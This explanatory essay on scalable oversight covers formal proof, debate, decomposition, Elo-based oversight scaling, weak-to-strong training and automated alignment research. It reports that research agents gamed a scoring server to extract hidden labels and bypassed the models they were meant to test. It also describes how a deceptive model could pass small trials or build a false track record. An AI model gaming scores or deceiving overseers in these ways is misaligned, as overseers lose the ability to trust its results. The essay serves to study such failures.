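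Overseers should also review some of the claims on which the expert and the model agreed. If the two agree on 900 claims out of 1,000 and 3 percent of those 900 are wrong, reviewing only the disagreements would miss 27 errors.

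## Choosing a method, and acting on claims that none can settle

Someone checking a claim has to choose among formal proof, decomposition and debate, or combine them. Each method leaves the checker something different to judge.

| | Formal proof | Decomposition | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it covers | Those with an exact formal statement, mostly in mathematics and software | Those that split into parts the checker can judge | Those where an opponent can find the flaw in a wrong answer and the judge can follow the objection |
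| What the checker still judges | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended | Every part, and whether the parts together imply the claim | The disputed point, and whether it decides the question |
| What the checker has to trust | The kernel, the axioms, the hardware and any definitions taken from a library | Whoever chose the split, and anyone else who judges a part | That at least one debater can and will argue for the truth |
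| Main cost | Reading or writing the statement, and computing power | The checker's time, which grows with the number of parts | Running two models, and collecting known answers to test the critic and the judge |
| How failure shows | The kernel rejects a bad proof, but nothing flags a wrong statement | A part fails or stays open, but nothing flags a missing part | The judge can't decide, but nothing flags a flaw that both models missed |

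Failures are more dangerous when the checker can't see them. If the kernel rejects a proof, the checker knows that the claim is still unresolved, but an undetected failure looks just like success. Another method is most useful for catching these undetected failures. For example, a critic can look for subclaims missing from a decomposition, or for a case in which a formal statement departs from its intended meaning.

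### Three claims for one overseer

Suppose an overseer at a software company has a week to deal with three claims from a model that knows more than she does. She programs well and has a degree in mathematics, but she doesn't specialize in the subject of any of the claims. A second model can act as critic. She has tested working with it on past claims, and found that it spots errors better than she does and that she doesn't simply copy its answers.

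One claim is a new theorem in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. She should ask for a formal proof, because the claim has an exact statement. If the statement uses only definitions from Lean's main library, reading it may take an hour. If it needs new definitions, the critic can look for an object that fits a formal definition but not the intended one. For example, a network with no points might be connected under the formal definition. The critic only has to name that network for her to decide whether it should count as connected.

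Once the kernel accepts the proof, almost the only open questions are whether the theorem is new and whether it matters. Answering them takes a literature search and someone who knows the field. If the model can't produce a formal proof, she should send the argument to a specialist rather than rely on her own reading.

The model has also rewritten the company's login system in 20,000 lines of code and claims that the new version is secure. Checking this claim takes all three methods. She first splits "secure" into properties: no input causes a memory error, nobody gets into an account without its password, passwords never appear in log files, and so on. A formal proof can rule out memory errors, and it may also cover the rule about account access if somebody can write that rule down exactly. For the rest, the critic searches for attacks and gets credit only for those that work on a test copy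 of the system.

To find out how much she can conclude from a failed search, she has a colleague plant 30 security holes in copies of the code. If the critic finds 27, its true success rate on such holes could still be as low as about 74 percent. Even if the rate is 90 percent, and changes of this size contain an average of two holes that occur independently, about 18 percent of changes will still contain at least one after the company has fixed everything the critic found. She also can't tell whether the code has holes of a kind that nobody listed, planted or thought to look for. So she can report which properties hold, but the claim that the system is secure stays unresolved.

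The remaining claim is that a two-year research plan is the best available way to find out whether the company's AI agents hide their mistakes. Nobody can state this claim formally, and it covers every rival plan, including those nobody has proposed. She can split off the parts that are easy to check, such as whether the budget adds up and whether earlier studies found what the plan says they found. The harder parts are judgment calls, such as whether the plan's tests would reveal the kind of hiding the company cares about. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* counts steering a body of research among the tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. People whose judgment is flawed on such tasks will also judge debates about them poorly.

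Debate is still somewhat useful here if the critic has to propose a rival plan, because comparing two plans is easier than deciding whether one is the best. If the model's plan beats five rivals, she learns that it looks better to her than those five, but not whether it is the best available. She can also replace the claim with a smaller one, that the first three months of the plan are worth their cost, and ask which results would be a reason to stop.

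### How success depends on the gap in ability

How much harder will her job be when the next model arrives? In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues approach this kind of question with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer, the Guard, and a model that tries to get past it, the Houdini. Each has a rating for that particular game, and the difference between the ratings gives the Guard's chance of winning:

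P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's. With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins 1 time in 11.

Engels and colleagues measure a model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They expect a model's rating in a particular game to stay flat while its general ability is too low for it to play at all. Above that level, the game rating would rise in a straight line with general ability, then level off once the model plays so well that more ability makes no difference.

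They tested this on a game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by bringing the total to 1, then 6, 11 and 16, so a program that uses this strategy can't get better. The ratings of programs written by different models followed the expected pattern, with some exceptions among the weaker models.

In the debate game, the Houdini argued both sides of a question for three rounds and the Guard judged. The questions came from four datasets, 20 from each. More capable judges did better on three of the datasets, while more capable debaters got about the same ratings as less capable ones. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a good judge could resist very persuasive models. But they also say that flat ratings are to be expected in an adversarial game. If both debaters improve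 together, their gains largely cancel out, so the result doesn't show how well a judge would do when the dishonest side is much stronger than the honest one.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates that when a model is 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability, oversight succeeds 51.7 percent of the time in debate. The estimates for the other games are 13.5 percent for Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, 10.0 percent for finding backdoors in code, and 9.4 percent for stopping a simulated AI from escaping. Debate's rate is less than 2 percentage points above chance, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, whereas an overseer who plays at random in the other games almost never wins. The models tested span only 274 points of general ability, so the figures for a gap of 400 extend the fitted straight lines beyond the data and assume that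 the trends don't level off.

These estimates already allow for closing the gap in steps, where each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose that a Guard is rated 400 points higher than a Houdini of equal general ability, and that each point of general ability adds one point to either rating. If the Houdini has 800 points more general ability, the Guard is rated 400 points lower and wins 9 percent of the time. If three intermediate models divide the gap into four steps of 200 points, the Guard at each step is rated 200 points higher than the Houdini and wins 76 percent of the time. All four steps succeed 33 percent of the time, and no other number of steps gives a higher chance of success.

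This calculation treats the steps as independent, and Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps. But a deceptive model that gets past one overseer becomes the next overseer, so one failure could compromise every later step.

### Learning more than the labels contain

Another approach is to accept that overseers will give a model some wrong labels, and hope that it learns to give right answers anyway. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using a weak model in place of the human overseer:

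1. They trained a weak model on correct answers.
2. The weak model labeled new questions, making some mistakes.
3. They trained a much stronger model, the student, on those labels.
4. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

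If the weak model is right 60 percent of the time, the student 75 percent and the strong model trained on correct answers 90 percent, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that only copied the weak model's answers would recover none of it.

With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80 percent when the training also rewarded it for making confident predictions. Results were particularly poor for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to how developers train assistants.

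Burns and colleagues suggest that this works because a strong model already has much of the knowledge it needs, so the labels only have to bring it out. The kind of mistakes the teacher makes also matters. If a teacher sorting email mislabels one message in five at random, a student that looks for a pattern can ignore the errors and end up more accurate than the teacher. But if the teacher labels every message in French as spam, the student may learn that too. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves a similar result for linear regression, a simple statistical method, where the student filters out noise in the labels but the teacher's blind spots limit what it can learn.

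Explanations of when a student will beat its teacher still differ. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists earlier theories that rely on the student having more capacity, on stronger safeguards against overfitting, or on stopping training before the student learns the teacher's errors. It then studies a case with none of these. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes an attempt to learn which of the teacher's labels to trust, and warns that confidently wrong labels can make the student fail completely when new data differ from the old.

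Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiment may be too easy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting human judgments, which could make them more likely to copy human mistakes than the student models in the experiment were. The students had also been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well, and nobody has written such text about superhuman work. An overseer without ground truth couldn't calculate the experiment's measure of success, because it requires correct answers. Weak-to-strong training may make a model right more often, but it doesn't show which of the model's claims are right.

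### Research by AI agents

In 2026, AI agents made rapid progress on this problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published that April, describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak one's labels. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical details. The strong and weak models were both small open models, and the task was to predict which of two chat replies is better. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23 percent of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97 percent in five days, for about $18,000.

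The 97 percent probably overstates how well the method works, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and keep whatever scored best. Results on other tasks are a fairer test. The best method recovered 94 percent of the gap in judging math answers and 47 percent in judging code. Another recovered 75 percent in math but made results worse for code. Anthropic also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own production training system, and the improvement was small enough to be noise. The company's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account, it was one that had recovered 78 percent.

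The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They couldn't see the correct labels, but a server gave them a score for each set of predictions. An agent could work out the right label for a question by changing its prediction for that question and checking whether the score went up. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. On the coding task, they skipped both models and ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected cheating.

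Wen and colleagues report that, for now, understanding and verifying the agents' methods takes far less time than inventing them would. They expect this to change if agents are rewarded only for results, and suggest also training them to make their work easy to follow. Anthropic warns of an "alien science" that people can't verify. It recommends using tests that agents can't tamper with and having people inspect the methods as well as the results.

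Chen, Wen and Kirchner put some of this into practice in a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in small models, including deception and flattery. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results, and a monitor compared the description with the code. The agents never saw the test questions. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also reduced the misbehavior on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about.

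Both studies gave the agents a score to improve. The paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), cautions that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The overseer's two-year research plan is that kind of research.

### Waiting for the outcome

When no checker can settle a claim, the outcome sometimes does. The model gives a probability, somebody records it, and a scoring rule later compares it with what happened. Under one common rule, the penalty is the square of the difference, so a forecast of 90 percent is penalized 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. If the model's actual estimate is 70 percent, its expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70 and 0.25 for reporting 90, so it does best by reporting its actual estimate.

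Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, propose training a model to state its reasoning as a series of predictions. A second model would score these immediately and be corrected whenever real outcomes came in. In a small test, they generated 2,048 short programs for each task and picked one. When they picked by running the programs, the chosen one gave the right output on 83 percent of the test inputs. When a judge picked by surface features, the figure was only 10 percent, lower than with 512 programs, because the larger set gave the judge more chances to be fooled.

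Reddy M and Karmakar describe reality as the one source of reward that nobody can game. But a model in training is rewarded on a measurement of reality, which can be gamed. Anthropic's agents did so by extracting answers from the scoring server. The outcome therefore has to come from a source the model can't influence. Reddy M and Karmakar also acknowledge that nobody knows how to make a claim like "this drug target is promising" exact enough to score.

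Checking predictions against outcomes can expose weaknesses that a reviewer would miss. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 17,429 questions drawn from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. Given four possible approaches to a problem, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 79 percent of the time about which one later succeeded. When asked whether a particular advance would happen by a certain date, it was right only 49 percent of the time. All six models were overconfident, and none scored above 53 percent on the date questions. Answering "no" every time would have scored 57 percent.

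The questions seem to test knowledge of fine details as well as forecasting, so the low scores may not be entirely due to poor foresight. Many of the questions describe a real result with a detail changed, and the models did about as badly on advances from before their training data ended. Newer models may do better.

In another of the tests, models had to propose their own solution to a problem, and graders rated the proposals from 0 to 10. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the score for specificity rose from 2.9 to 6.2 and the score for novelty from 2.4 to 4.9, but the score for resembling the approach that succeeded rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. A different approach might have worked too, but an overseer shouldn't take a more detailed research plan as a sign that the model knows what will work.

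Scoring by outcomes helps little when the outcomes are slow. If each research plan takes two years, any record of success will be about models the developer has since replaced. And even if the overseer's plan works, she won't know whether a rival plan would have worked better. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests testing models on research that was completed after their training data ended. That removes the wait, but it covers only questions people have managed to answer. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, add that some tasks, such as creative writing, have several good outcomes, whose quality can depend on the context or on long-term consequences.

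In most of science, later work exposes errors before they do too much harm. Waiting for that can be disastrous when mistakes are irreversible. If a flawed safety assessment leads a developer to release a dangerous model, the harm may come before anyone finds the flaw.

### Whether to rely on an unresolved claim

If the overseer can't settle a claim and can't wait, she can decline to rely on it, rely on it only where errors can be undone, or defer to the model based on its track record.

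How sure she needs to be depends on the stakes. If she gains B by relying on a true claim and loses L by relying on a false one, she comes out ahead on average when the probability that the claim is true is above L/(B + L). That threshold is 50 percent when L equals B, and 99 percent when L is 99 times B.

Declining makes sense when she has no good reason to think the probability is that high. If overseers consistently turn down claims they can't settle, developers also have a reason to build models that supply certificates. But declining also means losing some right answers, and doing nothing isn't always safe. If the company's old login system has known security flaws, keeping it may be more dangerous than switching to a new one that nobody can fully check.

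An overseer needs less certainty about a claim if she relies on it only where errors can be undone, because the possible loss is smaller. She could give the new login system to 1 percent of customers and keep the old one ready, or fund the research plan for just three months, and learn from the outcome. This works only if somebody notices the error. If a fault affects one login in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 logins has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. Some of the damage may also be permanent, because the company can restore the old software but can't take back passwords that an attacker has copied. The overseer should therefore check whether errors really can be undone, and the first trial should use accounts that contain nothing private. A model that is trying to deceive its overseers might also behave well in a small trial and misbehave only when the stakes are higher.

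Deferring to the model is often the most accurate policy when it is nearly always right. People already defer to doctors and engineers whose work they can't judge. The overseer could reasonably take the model's word that its theorem is new, because a mistake would do little more than embarrass her. When the stakes are higher, she needs a long record of accurate claims before she defers. To be 95 percent confident that a model errs less than once in 1,000 claims, she needs about 3,000 randomly chosen claims with no errors.

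Even a long track record can mislead, because it covers only claims that somebody could settle, and the rest are probably harder. A deceptive model could build a good record on claims people can check and lie about the others. An honest model's record may also look too good, because reviewers have missed some of its mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that models make mistakes people wouldn't think to look for. For example, a research agent might save a test for deceptive behavior under a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. When thousands of overseers defer to copies of one model, a single blind spot can mislead them all.
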